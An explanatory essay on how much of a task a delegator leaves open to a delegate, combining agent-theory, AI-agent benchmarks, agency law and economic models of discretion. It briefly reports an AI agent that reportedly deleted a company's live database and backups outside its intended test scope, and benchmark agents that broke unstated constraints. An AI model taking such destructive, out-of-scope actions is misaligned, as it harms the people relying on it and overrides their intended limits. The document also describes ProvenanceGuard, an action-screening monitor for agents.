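# Open and closed delegation: how much of the plan to leave to the delegate

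## What is handed over when a task is delegated

In delegation, one party, the delegator, relies on another, the delegate, to carry out a task. Either party may be a person, an organisation or a machine. For example, a manager may delegate to an analyst, a hospital to a cleaning firm, or a programmer to an AI system that writes and runs code. In closed delegation, the delegator lists the actions and the delegate only executes them. In open delegation, the delegator leaves part of the task unspecified, at the extreme everything except the result, and the delegate has to choose how to do it. Most instructions fall somewhere between the two. The more the delegator leaves open, the more the plan depends on the delegate's knowledge and the more the outcome can surprise the delegator.

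Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, drew the distinction in this form at the end of the 1990s. They worked on multi-agent systems, in which several programs divide work among themselves and with people. *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) gave three reasons why the field needed a theory of delegation. First, researchers commonly described a software agent as something that performs a task on behalf of someone else, which means little without an account of what delegating a task involves. Second, an agent's autonomy had to be based on the kind and level of delegation it had received. Third, cooperation requires matching attitudes, with one party delegating a goal and the other adopting it.

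### A task is an action and a result

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines delegation as including in one's own plan an action that one needs or wants from another party. Weak delegation requires no request. For example, someone delegates weakly by having a parcel sent to an empty house, knowing that the neighbour always takes parcels in. An instruction is an attempt at strict delegation, which adds an agreement in which the delegate knows that the delegator relies on it, accepts the task and commits to it.

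A task can be written as a pair, x = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action brings about. A delegator who mentions only the action also delegates some result of it, and one who mentions only the result also delegates at least one action that produces it. In the second case, the delegator may not know which action that will be.

Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month to keep its files with a cloud provider, and a manager there asks an assistant, human or software, to do something about it. The instruction could take three forms:

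- "Delete these three named backup folders."
- "Cut the storage bill by a fifth without touching live data."
- "Cut the storage bill."

An order to delete the folders specifies an action and, with it, the result that the folders are gone. "Cut the storage bill" specifies only a result, so the assistant has to choose the action. It might compress old files, move them to a cheaper class of storage, renegotiate the contract or delete things, and the manager may never learn which. A manager who asks for a result therefore also delegates whichever means the assistant picks, unless the instruction rules it out.

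The pair also shows that an order to act does not include the manager's further purpose. The manager wanted a lower bill but delegated only the deletion of the three folders, with whatever result that has. If the folders sit in capacity that the company has already paid for, deleting them saves nothing, but the assistant has still done the whole task.

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) expresses this difference with two operators, one for responsibility for achieving a state of affairs and one for responsibility for executing an action. Under either operator, a delegate can order someone else to do the work but remains responsible for it. Norman and Reed take as an axiom that if x is responsible for y's being responsible for a result, then x is responsible for the result too. They base this on the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. The rival system of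 Belnap and Perloff does not allow such an axiom, because in that system the statement that x brings it about that y brings something about is false whenever x and y are different parties. The legal maxim seems the better guide for judging a delegation, because a manager who orders a deletion can hardly deny responsibility for it.

### From fully specified to barely specified

Falcone and Castelfranchi place every delegation on a scale according to how completely the delegator specifies the task. "Pure executive" delegation, which they also call "close" delegation, is at one end of the scale, where the delegator expects the delegate only to carry out one or more elementary actions. Delegation is open whenever the task is less fully specified than this. The delegator may name only a result, or an action so complex or abstract ("tidy up the backups") that the delegate still has to work out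 what it consists of.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define open and closed delegation by what the parties believe. A delegation is closed for the delegator when the delegator believes the task is complete as stated, and closed for the delegate when the delegate believes so. The same instruction can therefore be closed for one and open for the other. A manager may think "archive last year's projects" is a plain order while the assistant sees a dozen choices in it, or the reverse. Falcone and Castelfranchi name such differences in how finely each side reads an instruction as a source of misunderstanding and conflict.

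Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011), in *A Delegation-Based Collaborative Robotic Framework*, used the action and result pair in a system where human operators and unmanned aircraft delegate tasks to each other. They found the original discussion illuminating but informal, so they added a logic and a data structure. The aircraft has a great deal of flexibility if the operator specifies a goal and no plan, but little if the operator specifies a single elementary action. In one of their examples, the aircraft scan two areas at the same time and then fly to a destination. Every step is an elementary action, but the task still leaves open which aircraft does each step and when it starts and ends. Fixing any of these values further reduces the aircraft's autonomy.

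Doherty and colleagues also attach constraints to a delegation. *Delegation‐Based Collaboration* includes them in the task, which becomes a triple of plan, goal and constraints. This matters for the middle version of the storage instruction, which prescribes no action but sets a target and rules out some ways of reaching it.

| Instruction | Actions fixed | Result and limits fixed | Left to the delegate |
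|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete these three named backup folders" | Deletion of three folders | The folders are gone | Details of the deletion, and what to do if it fails |
| "Cut the storage bill by a fifth without touching live data" | None | A bill of $8,000 or less, live data untouched | The whole plan, within the limit |
| "Cut the storage bill" | None | A lower bill | The plan, the size of the saving, and what has to stay safe |

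Neither version of the bill-cutting instruction specifies any actions. They differ in how much the manager says about the result, so an instruction can become more open without losing any steps. A limit also protects only what it names. An assistant told not to touch live data could delete every backup the company owns without breaking that limit.

### Leaving open when to act

Besides the plan, a delegator can leave open whether and when to act. Falcone and Castelfranchi give the form "if it is the case, then do x", in which the action may be definite but the delegate has to decide what condition would call for it, and then watch for that condition. For example, "Delete these three folders if we need the space" specifies every folder but leaves the assistant to judge what counts as needing space.

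Stating the condition removes most of that openness. "Delete these three folders when the disk is 90 per cent full" still hands over the job of checking, but the delegate only has to read one number. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out in a footnote that testing a condition can itself be a complex action that needs its own plan, and then the delegation is open again even though the delegator stated the condition in full. "Delete these folders once nobody depends on them" states its condition in full, but finding out whether anybody depends on them could take a week and involve more judgement than the deletion.

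### Discretion and the kinds of autonomy

A delegate has discretion over a task to the extent that the delegator has left decisions about it to the delegate. Open delegation always leaves some discretion, because the delegate has to do work that the instruction does not mention to reach a result. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this work meta-actions, meaning actions that operate on other actions. The delegate must at least find a plan and apply it, and sometimes choose between plans. With "cut the storage bill", the assistant has to find out what the company stores and what each part costs, think of ways to save, compare them and pick. Since the manager set no target, the assistant must also decide when to stop.

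A delegator can hand over a single meta-action. A manager who asks an assistant to "find three ways to cut the storage bill" delegates the search but keeps the choice and the execution. The delegator can also decide separately who checks the outcome, if anyone. The manager might read next month's invoice, accept the assistant's own report, ask a third party such as the finance department, or leave the outcome unchecked. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that a delegate's autonomy grows with the openness of the task, with the decisions left to it, and with the checks that the delegator gives up or passes to it. A manager can therefore leave the plan wide open and still keep close control by inspecting everything.

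They distinguish three kinds of autonomy by what the delegate may decide. A delegate with executive autonomy only carries out the plan it received. One with planning autonomy may choose its own plan for the goal it received, and one with goal autonomy may have or find goals of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, instead use "execution autonomy" for the degree of openness itself. In ordinary speech "autonomous" also means self-sufficient. A delegate that brings its own tools and budget is more autonomous in that sense, whatever its instructions, because it depends less on the delegator.

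They set aside goal autonomy, meaning any goals the delegate might pursue for itself, and study only a delegate that wants to help. Economists start from the opposite case, the principal-agent problem, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes as delegation to an agent whose motivations are not aligned with those of the principal, the economists' word for the delegator. Assuming a willing delegate makes the Italian theory narrower, but it means that any failure the theory identifies can occur even when the delegate wants to help.

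Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who cite the 1998 theory, distinguish two things in their framework for AI agents. One is how coarse the objective is, since the delegate may have to break it down, and the other is how much freedom the delegate has in pursuing the parts. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, describes a series of levels at which the AI agent takes on more responsibility. At first the agent only executes. At higher levels it also forms the executable actions, then breaks goals into sub-goals, and at the top levels it interprets the goal, though the goal belongs to the human throughout. The division into executive, planning and goal autonomy does not treat interpretation separately. Yet an assistant told to "cut the storage bill" has to work out, before it can plan, whether the manager means this month's invoice or the yearly cost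 and how much inconvenience is acceptable, and it can do this without adopting a goal of its own.

### Why delegators leave plans open, and the price

The obvious reasons for open delegation are that the delegator lacks the skill to make the plan or would rather spend the time on something else. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept both but put more weight on the delegator's ignorance of the world and how it is changing. Often the delegator could not specify the task fully even with enough skill and time, because the right action depends on local facts that only the delegate will have, and only once the work is under way. For example, the manager does not know which folders a program read last night. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000) argue in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* that a delegator who wants to exploit local knowledge cannot specify the delegation fully. Ignorance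 of local facts is the strongest of the reasons, since neither training the delegator nor giving them more time would remove it.

When a delegator hands over part of a larger plan and leaves that part open, the delegate may not know the rest of the plan, and the delegator may not know how the delegate is doing its part. They then work on a plan that nobody knows in full, even though someone knows each part. This makes the arrangement flexible, but a delegate can also change its own part for good reasons and wreck another. For example, an assistant might delete backups that a colleague was about to restore from.

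Falcone and Castelfranchi claim that delegating actions to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions as it performs them. This openness can be minor, as when a mover told to carry a box decides where to put each foot. But what counts as an elementary action depends on who is looking, and an order to delete three folders involves more decisions than it seems to. One folder may be in use, another may contain a link to a live directory, and the provider may offer both permanent deletion and a bin that empties after thirty days. A script that runs three delete commands makes none of these decisions, so delegation to it is fully closed, though not obviously safer. When the delegate can notice such things, delegation can be more or less closed, but not completely.

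Open delegation makes the delegate less predictable, as the 1999 paper concedes early on. The better a delegate is at solving problems, choosing between alternatives and planning, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to do something the delegator didn't expect. The paper gives reasoning for this but reports no measurements. The reasoning is plausible because a planner that considers more plans will more often settle on one the delegator never thought of. This is also why open delegation is useful, since a delegator who could foresee every plan would have little need of a planner. A surprise is a drawback only if the delegator would have refused the plan on learning of it.

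For this reason Falcone and Castelfranchi tie the degree of openness to the delegator's trust in particular abilities of the delegate. A delegator who leaves the plan open relies on the delegate to find a plan, choose well among several, persist with it, secure the resources and check its own performance. Few delegates are equally reliable at all of these. The delegator can separately keep the planning, the choice or the checking from the outset or, as their 2001 paper adds, take it back during the work. For example, a manager who trusts the assistant to find savings but doubts that it can tell which data matter can delegate the search and keep the choice.

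## Finding out what an instruction leaves open

A manager who wants to delegate the search for savings but keep the choice of files first has to notice that the instruction leaves both open, and the assistant has to notice this before it starts work. An instruction has no blank fields to show what is missing, so the reader has to work out what a complete version would contain.

### Listing the open points

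Researchers who test AI agents instead start with a complete instruction, weaken part of it and watch what the agent does. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, did this with 69 tasks from software operations, such as deleting an expired file or shortening the time for which a system keeps its logs. They varied separately how clearly each instruction gave the action, the object and the environment. An instruction can be clear about one of these and vague about another. If four folders are old, "Delete the old one" is clear about the action but not about the object. An access-control model from NIST, the US standards institute, requires the same three attributes, plus the identity of whoever is acting, before a computer system allows a request.

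*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) divides an action more finely, into operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. In its example, "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval for it.

A reader can find many of the open points by writing down two plans that fit every word of the instruction and differ as much as possible. For "cut the storage bill", one plan compresses last year's logs and saves $200 a month. The other deletes every backup older than a month, moves the live files to slower and cheaper storage, and saves $6,000. The plans differ in the size of the saving, the method, the files affected and the number of people who will notice, so all of these are open. But both plans assume that the assistant starts now and does the work itself. A list of nine points helps to catch such shared assumptions:

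1. Result: what has to be true at the end, and how much of it is enough?
2. Method: which kinds of action may bring it about?
3. Object: which particular things may the delegate act on?
4. Scope: how far may the effects reach beyond those things?
5. Timing: when should the delegate act, or what event should trigger the action?
6. Limits: what has to stay as it is, and what needs permission?
7. Resources: what money, time, tools and access may the delegate use?
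8. Checking: who finds out whether the result holds?
9. Passing on: may the delegate give part of the work to someone else?

Object and scope are easy to confuse. Ji and colleagues score them separately because a command can act on the right object and still do more than the task needs. They cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company with a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The user meant the agent to act only in the test environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

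A point the instruction omits is not open if the context settles it. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that the parties may not need to mention who checks the work, because their roles or earlier dealings can settle it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts information wherever an agent can find it, including in the descriptions of its tools and the answers those tools return.

### Goal, context and constraint

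Huang and colleagues sort information by its role in the task. The goal covers the final state and what counts as finished. Context covers the things, inputs and surroundings the delegate needs to know about. Constraints cover permitted actions, access, approval and what must stay unchanged. Each kind of information can be ambiguous, when the words allow several reasonable readings, or missing, when a key requirement is absent.

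One of their tasks is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. To make the goal ambiguous, they asked for "a suitable summary" of the file instead. To make it missing, they gave the file's location without saying what the agent should produce from it. The six combinations might look like this for the storage bill:

| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get storage under control" | "Here is the login for our storage account" |
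| Context | "Cut the bill for the old project", when there are two old projects | "Cut the bill", with no mention of which bill |
| Constraint | "Leave anything important alone" | No mention of what has to survive |

The borders between the kinds are partly convention. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds because it separates inputs (which dataset?) from background knowledge (who is "the team"?). It also lists missing thresholds under constraints, whereas Huang and colleagues put completion requirements under the goal, so the size of the saving could go under either. The most useful distinction is between constraints and the rest, because agents in Huang and colleagues' tests often failed to finish when the goal was unclear, but when a constraint was missing they usually finished and broke it.

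"Underspecified" has no settled meaning in this literature. Huang and colleagues use it for both ambiguous and missing information. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information without which nobody could do the task, and call a request with several valid readings semantically ambiguous. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its context. This last usage is the most helpful for delegation, because an earlier message from the manager can settle what the instruction's wording leaves open.

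### Licences and gaps

Removing information from an instruction can turn it into a different but complete task, with nothing left for the delegate to find out. Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information at a time from 13 office tasks, producing 233 shortened instructions, and had AI agents attempt each one several times. The agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54, and reliably inferred what was missing on 15. The other 18 had become different tasks that made sense on their own. In one of their examples, a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, and nothing in the shorter version shows that an age range is missing.

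An open point is a licence if the delegator meant to leave the choice to the delegate, and a gap if the delegator has a view but did not state it. An instruction can therefore be very open without being underspecified, if every open point is a licence. When the manager says only "Cut the storage bill", the manager may not care whether the assistant compresses old files or moves them to cheaper storage, but may care a great deal about keeping signed contracts.

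Some work on AI agents gives users little room to leave choices to the agent. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for describing agents' capabilities, treats "optimize the code" and "organize the bookshelf" as underspecified. At the next level of skill, the agent talks to the user until the goal is fully specified, including details such as the airline and ticket class for a flight. But someone who only wants the books off the floor has no preference between sorting by genre and by author, and would have to invent one to answer the agent's question.

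Treating every open point as permission is no better. In logic, "she posted the letter" implies "she posted the letter or burned it", but the command "post this letter" does not imply "post this letter or burn it". Aloni's *On choice-offering imperatives* explains that people naturally hear the second command as offering a choice, which the recipient could use to justify burning the letter. Aloni and Ciardelli's *A logical account of free choice imperatives* treats a command as a partial specification of a set of options. Compressing files and deleting them would both cut the bill, but that doesn't mean the manager has offered a choice between them.

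Even an explicit "or" may not leave the choice to the delegate. Aloni notes elsewhere that a sentence with "or" doesn't imply free choice on the reading where the speaker could add "but I don't know which". A manager who writes "delete the January or the February backups, whichever we've already copied" mentions two options but wants only the copied set deleted. *Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions* argues that an "or" in a command gives the addressee the choice only in the special case where the addressee's preferences decide between the options.

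An instruction can also grant a choice that the delegator did not mean to grant. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, an agent must find times for a meeting. The complete instruction forbids it to open certain protected files. The version with a missing constraint drops the ban and adds the phrase "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Anyone reading only that text would take it as permission, and a manager who wrote it would have little reason to complain. Yet an agent that opens the protected files still fails the compliance check. The check in this task therefore measures whether the agent guessed an unstated wish more than whether it followed its instruction.

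Falcone and Castelfranchi's idea of entitlement suggests when a delegate can safely rely on a licence. A delegate is entitled to do something when both parties know that the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. The delegator's private indifference is not enough, because the delegate cannot see it. A reader therefore needs a third mark besides "licence" and "gap", which is "unclear", for points where the evidence does not show what the delegator wants.

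### Signs of what the delegator wants

Riedl and Desai point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that law and computer science both recognise the problem of underspecified instructions, and the law has worked on it for longer. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024) reproduces the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law. A delegate may do what the delegator's words and conduct state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the delegator's objectives, as the delegate reasonably understands them. If the delegate knows what the delegator means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the delegate should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the delegator's expense, but not a games console.

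New York's commercial code ranks the evidence about what an agreement means. According to the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), express terms come first, followed by the parties' conduct under the same agreement, their conduct in earlier transactions, and the custom of the trade. The ranking applies only when these sources can't reasonably be read as consistent. The same order makes sense for delegation, because evidence about the particular manager and task is more informative than evidence about managers in general.

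Each of these signs can mislead:

- Customs differ. An assistant that has learned from software companies to delete logs after a month could do serious damage at a bank. The New York code counts the customs of the trade in which the parties work, and others that they know of or should.
- Silence about earlier work may mean that the manager never noticed it. The code treats silence as acceptance only if the other party knew what was happening and had a chance to object.
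- A routine act can have an unusual effect. In one of the casebook's exercises, a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit cheques, and receives one on which a printed notice makes endorsement a release of all claims against the payer. She understands her authority to cover deposits only, so the usual act would go beyond it.

The delegator's wider plan is often the best clue, but the delegate may have to guess it. A cheaper contract starting next year is useless if the company is short of cash this month and the manager wants savings now, but it may be the best option if the company is planning next year's budget. The delegator's confidence that everything is obvious is weak evidence that it is. Tomašev and colleagues describe how experienced people make wrong assumptions about what a less experienced colleague knows, and so give underspecified requests.

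The delegate can also use how easily it could undo an action to help tell a licence from a gap. Most delegators care about permanent loss, so silence about deletion is more likely to be a gap than silence about compression.

### Does the instruction have to determine one plan?

She and colleagues call a request underspecified when the request and its context do not uniquely determine the sequence of actions that the user intends. They built this definition into ProvenanceGuard, a program that examines an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. An action is a pair (t, a), where t is a tool and a is the settings for it. The action is admissible if the tool suits the current step, the settings suit it too, and every setting that should come from the context does. An admissible action passes only if

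¬∃(t′, a′): (t′, a′) ≢ (t, a) ∧ Admissible(t′, a′),

meaning that no different action is also admissible. If a user says "handle it" about a request for payment, paying and declining are both admissible, so the program blocks the payment.

Read literally, this definition makes almost every open delegation defective. The manager might be equally happy with compression and with cheaper storage, but the instruction fails the test because it allows both. She and colleagues soften the definition by exempting text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, and tools that only read information. The formula also doesn't count equivalent actions against an instruction. This would solve the problem if "equivalent" meant "equally welcome to the delegator", but the formula doesn't define the term, and readers often can't tell from an instruction's text which actions are equally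 welcome.

Across 11 language models, ProvenanceGuard intervened on average in 13.0 per cent of 326 runs in which the agent was correctly carrying out its task. Some of these interventions may have been justified, because the agent may have reached the correct action by guessing. The figure also includes interventions over tools and settings, so it doesn't show how often the uniqueness condition alone interrupts correct runs.

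The same test can be too lenient, because it judges each action against the current step of the agent's own plan. Suppose the assistant has already decided to delete the March backup. Deleting it may be the only action that fits that step, so the action passes, even though the important choice was the earlier one to delete the backup rather than compress it. She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can be justified within a plan that is wrong.

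Armesto and Kolb ask a different question. They call an episode of work open when the conditions for valid action are still materially underspecified as the work begins, whether in meaning, evidence, method or authority. For example, an assistant told to rebook a trip may not know the arrival deadline (meaning), which version of the travel policy applies (evidence), whether to reserve a fare before asking (method) or how much extra it may spend without approval (authority). They express each gap as a probability:

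Cᵢ = 1 − Pr(dimension i is sufficiently specified).

Armesto and Kolb's definition allows for licences, because many actions can satisfy the same conditions. "Cut the bill by a fifth using any of these four methods" can be closed under this definition while failing the uniqueness test. The definition also covers a problem that the uniqueness test misses, which is that the assistant can be certain the manager wants a cheaper contract and still have no authority to sign one. The definition's weakness is the word "sufficiently", which leaves the hardest judgement to the reader. Armesto and Kolb offer a conceptual framework without experiments, whereas She and colleagues tested a working program.

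A better test for open delegation combines the two. An instruction is underspecified if, in context, it allows at least two plans and the delegator would object to one of them or clearly prefer another. The delegate also needs the authority to carry out whichever plan it chooses.

### Coarse goals and free delegates

Tomašev and colleagues separate a request's granularity, or how coarse it is, from the delegate's autonomy, and they treat monitoring as another dimension. For example, "Cut the storage bill, but show me each step before you take it" combines a coarse goal with little autonomy.

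These dimensions roughly match openness, discretion and control in Falcone and Castelfranchi's older account, but they also link the first two, since open delegation always leaves some discretion. The storage example supports this link, because a manager who approves every step still depends on the assistant to think of the steps and never sees the options it leaves out. But the newer division is a useful reminder that an unspecified point is not automatically the delegate's to decide.

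### The storage instruction, point by point

Suppose the manager writes only "cut the storage bill". The assistant knows that the bill is $10,000 a month, that last quarter the manager approved moving finished projects to cheaper storage, and that auditors are examining the company's records.

| Point | What is open | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The size of the saving, and how soon it has to appear | Gap | A manager with a budget probably has a figure in mind |
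| Method | Compressing finished projects or moving them to cheaper storage | Licence | The manager approved a similar step before, and the assistant can undo both |
| Method | Deleting files for good | Gap | The manager is unlikely to be indifferent to a permanent loss |
| Object | Which files to include besides finished projects | Unclear | The earlier approval did not cover them |
| Scope | Whether other teams may have to wait longer for files | Unclear | The manager may not know that cheaper storage can be slower |
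| Timing | Which day to start | Licence | A day or two makes little difference to a monthly bill |
| Limits | Which records have to survive | Gap | The auditors may need them |
| Resources | Whether to pay one-off fees for a later saving | Unclear | Neither the instruction nor earlier dealings cover it |
| Checking | Who confirms that the moved files still open | Unclear | The invoice will show the saving but not the state of the files |
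| Passing on | Whether an outside firm may handle the files | Gap | The company will have a view on who sees its records |

Some of these points need more attention than others. Pu and colleagues had a language model rate each piece of information in a task as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it). They ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability) to choose which to remove. If nothing shows which records the auditors need, that gap scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The size of the saving might score 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, since last quarter's saving gives some idea of what the manager considers enough. Guessability is the less reliable rating when the delegate does the scoring, because a delegate that is about to guess wrongly may well think the answer is obvious.

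## Calculating what discretion gains and what it risks

Listing the open points shows what the delegate would decide. Whether the delegator should allow this depends on how much more the delegate knows and how differently it would choose. Bengt Holmström modelled this trade-off in the late 1970s, in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980), and economists still start from his model. It reduces a task to choosing one number, which leaves out much of what makes real delegation hard, but it gives an exact loss for each amount of discretion.

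### One number that only the delegate can see

Suppose the manager wants the assistant to decide how many days the company keeps its backups. The right number depends on how often people restore old files, which only the assistant can see. As far as the manager knows, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right. Keeping backups too long wastes money, and deleting them too soon leaves someone without a file they need. The assistant is cautious and would keep backups longer than the manager would with the same information.

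Holmström's model puts this on a scale from 0 to 1. The right action is θ, which economists call the state, and every value of θ on the scale is equally likely. If the delegate takes action d, the delegator loses (d − θ)², so an error of 20 days is four times as bad as an error of 10. The delegate prefers d to equal θ + b, where b is its bias. The delegator can't pay the delegate for choosing well and can only commit in advance to a set of permitted actions.

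In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) restate the model and give the formulas for the three losses below. The backup example and its figures illustrate those formulas and are not taken from any paper.

With no discretion, the manager has to pick one number for every case. The best choice is the middle, 50 days, and the expected loss is the variance of the state:

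∫₀¹ (½ − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

With full discretion, the assistant always chooses θ + b. The error is b in every state, so the loss is b². Full discretion therefore beats no discretion only if b² is below 1/12, so the bias must be below about 0.29, or 29 days.

The manager can also let the assistant choose any number up to a cap, c. The assistant then gets its way as long as θ + b is no more than c, and chooses c in every higher state. The expected loss has one term for each of these cases:

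L(c) = (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. Putting that cap back into the formula gives an expected loss of

b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to ½.

The best cap sometimes forces the assistant to choose too low a number. With a bias of 30 days, the cap is 70 days, and it binds whenever the right number is above 40. The assistant then chooses 70, which is too high if the right number is between 40 and 70 and too low if it is between 70 and 100. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general rule that the cap should be the action the delegator would choose knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind.

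| Bias | Best cap | Loss with no discretion | Loss with full discretion | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (10 days) | 0.9 (90 days) | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 (30 days) | 0.7 (70 days) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 (50 days) | 0.5 (50 days) | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, the cap adds little to the benefit of letting the assistant decide. At 0.3, full discretion is worse than none, but discretion under a cap is better than either. A manager who compared only "decide everything myself" with "let the assistant decide" would wrongly conclude that this assistant should decide nothing. At 0.5, the assistant would choose the cap in every state, so discretion has no value.

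### Why uncertainty favours discretion

Suppose the right number of days could be anything from 0 to 200, and the assistant's bias is still 30 days. The width of the range, w, rises from 1 to 2. With no discretion, the loss is w²/12, which quadruples from 0.083 to 0.333. With full discretion, the loss stays at 0.09 because the assistant is wrong by 30 days each time. Under the best cap, now 170 days, the loss is b² − 4b³/(3w), or 0.072.

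The capped loss is higher than the 0.054 of the narrower range, so the manager is worse off in absolute terms. But the loss from deciding alone has risen much more, so the value of discretion, meaning the loss it avoids, rises from 0.029 to 0.261. Anesi and Seidmann show that in this uniform model the value always rises with the width of the range, as long as the bias is small enough for discretion to have any value.

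This makes precise Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument that delegators leave plans open because they don't know local facts. The gain from discretion depends on how large the delegate's bias is relative to the delegator's uncertainty. A manager who already knows the right number to within a few days gains little by leaving the choice to even a well-meaning assistant, while one who knows almost nothing can tolerate a good deal of bias.

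### Separating mistakes from conflicting aims

Holmström's delegate never misreads the state. A simple extension of his model has the delegate act on θ + ε, where the error ε is independent of θ and has mean zero and variance s². The expected loss under full discretion then becomes b² + s².

Suppose one assistant reads the state perfectly but has a bias of 30 days, while another shares the manager's aims but misreads the right number by 30 days, half the time too high and half the time too low. With full discretion, the loss is 0.09 in both cases. The manager can tell the two assistants apart by the direction of their past errors, but not by the size of the loss, because bias pushes errors all the same way while honest mistakes average out.

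The two assistants need different limits. A cap of 70 days reduces the biased assistant's loss to 0.054 but the error-prone assistant's only to 0.072, because a cap can't help when the reading is too low. Adding a floor of 30 days reduces the error-prone assistant's loss to 0.054 as well.

The error-prone assistant needs no limits if it knows how unreliable its readings are. It can tell that a reading of 110 days is 30 too high, because nothing above 100 can be right, and that a reading of −10 is 30 too low. An assistant that corrects for this has an expected loss of only 0.036 with full discretion. So if a delegate shares the delegator's aims, overconfidence is a stronger reason for limits than error is.

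Anesi and Seidmann prove that, at intermediate levels of bias, a less competent delegate can be better than an expert with the same bias. Their less competent delegate cannot tell certain states apart. The result also holds in Holmström's model.

Suppose the bias is 20 days and the assistant can see only whether the right number is above or below 50. The manager permits two choices, 25 days and 75 days. When the number is below 50, the assistant expects it to be 25 and would like 45, which is closer to 25 than to 75, so it chooses 25, as the manager wishes. The expected loss is 0.021. Given the same two options, an expert with the same bias would choose 75 whenever the right number was above 30. Even under the best cap for the manager to set, the expected loss with the expert is 0.029, because the expert can use its extra knowledge to serve its own preference as well as the manager's.

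### When one continuous range is best

A cap leaves the delegate one unbroken range of actions. Economists call this interval delegation, which is convenient because the delegator has to state only an upper or lower limit. Holmström found the best single range to permit (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024, *Delegation with Endogenous States*). Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that no other permitted set does better in the uniform case.

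Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions for a single range to be best in a much wider class of problems, and show that those conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Ball and Gao's version of the condition for a constant bias shows what alignment contributes. If f(θ) is the probability density of the state, a single range is best when

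f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b

for every state. In words, higher states must not become rare too quickly. The smaller the bias, the steeper the decline can be. A uniform density doesn't decline at all, so it always passes.

The bias may also vary with the state. For example, an assistant might keep unimportant files far too long but handle important ones exactly as the manager would. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano found that when the bias is sensitive enough to the state, the delegator does best by permitting only two actions.

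Permitted sets commonly have gaps when there are only a few possible states. Anesi and Seidmann study T equally likely states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the bias is no more than 1/[2(T − 1)], the delegator can permit only the T right actions and get the right one every time. Suppose backups need 0, 50 or 100 days, depending on the kind of project. An assistant with a bias of 20 days would prefer 20 days for the first kind. If the manager permits only 0, 50 and 100, the assistant will choose 0 because it is closer to 20 than 50 is. If the manager permitted everything up to a cap, the assistant would choose 20.

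With a bias of 30 days, the assistant would jump from 0 to 50. The paper's formulas then give a best permitted set of about 3, 57 and 103 days. Raising the options slightly makes the next one unattractive enough that the assistant stays where it is. The expected loss is 0.002, compared with 0.09 under full discretion. The last option is higher than any number that could be right, so someone writing a simple limit would not think to include it.

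Anesi and Seidmann's example is a jury that is too eager to reach a verdict. If it suspects murder but can't prove it, it may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge. A judge can prevent this by forbidding conviction on the lesser charge unless the jury agrees that the defendant committed that offence.

### When more uncertainty makes discretion less valuable

The rule that uncertainty favours discretion holds in Anesi and Seidmann's model when extra states that are equally likely and evenly spaced widen the range on both sides. They show that it can fail otherwise, using an example with three states that are not equally likely.

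For example, suppose the right number of days is equally likely to be 50 or 150, and the bias is 45 days. If the manager permits only those two numbers, the assistant always picks the right one. This saves 0.25 compared with fixing the number at 100 days.

Now suppose that instead of 50, the lower number could be either 30 or 70. The average hasn't changed but the uncertainty has grown, and the loss from fixing the number at 100 days rises to 0.27. But the assistant can exploit the difference between 30 and 70. The manager's best option is to permit 55, 95 and 150 days, which still leaves a loss of 0.031. Discretion therefore reduces the loss by 0.239, less than before.

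This kind of added uncertainty let the assistant act more on its bias. Before relying on the general rule, a delegator should ask whether the new uncertainty is about facts that greatly change the right action, or about small differences that a biased delegate can use to justify the action it prefers.

### Handing over the decision or asking for a report

A manager who lacks information could ask the assistant for the right number and then decide. But an assistant that wants longer storage has a reason to exaggerate, and a manager who knows this will discount what it reports.

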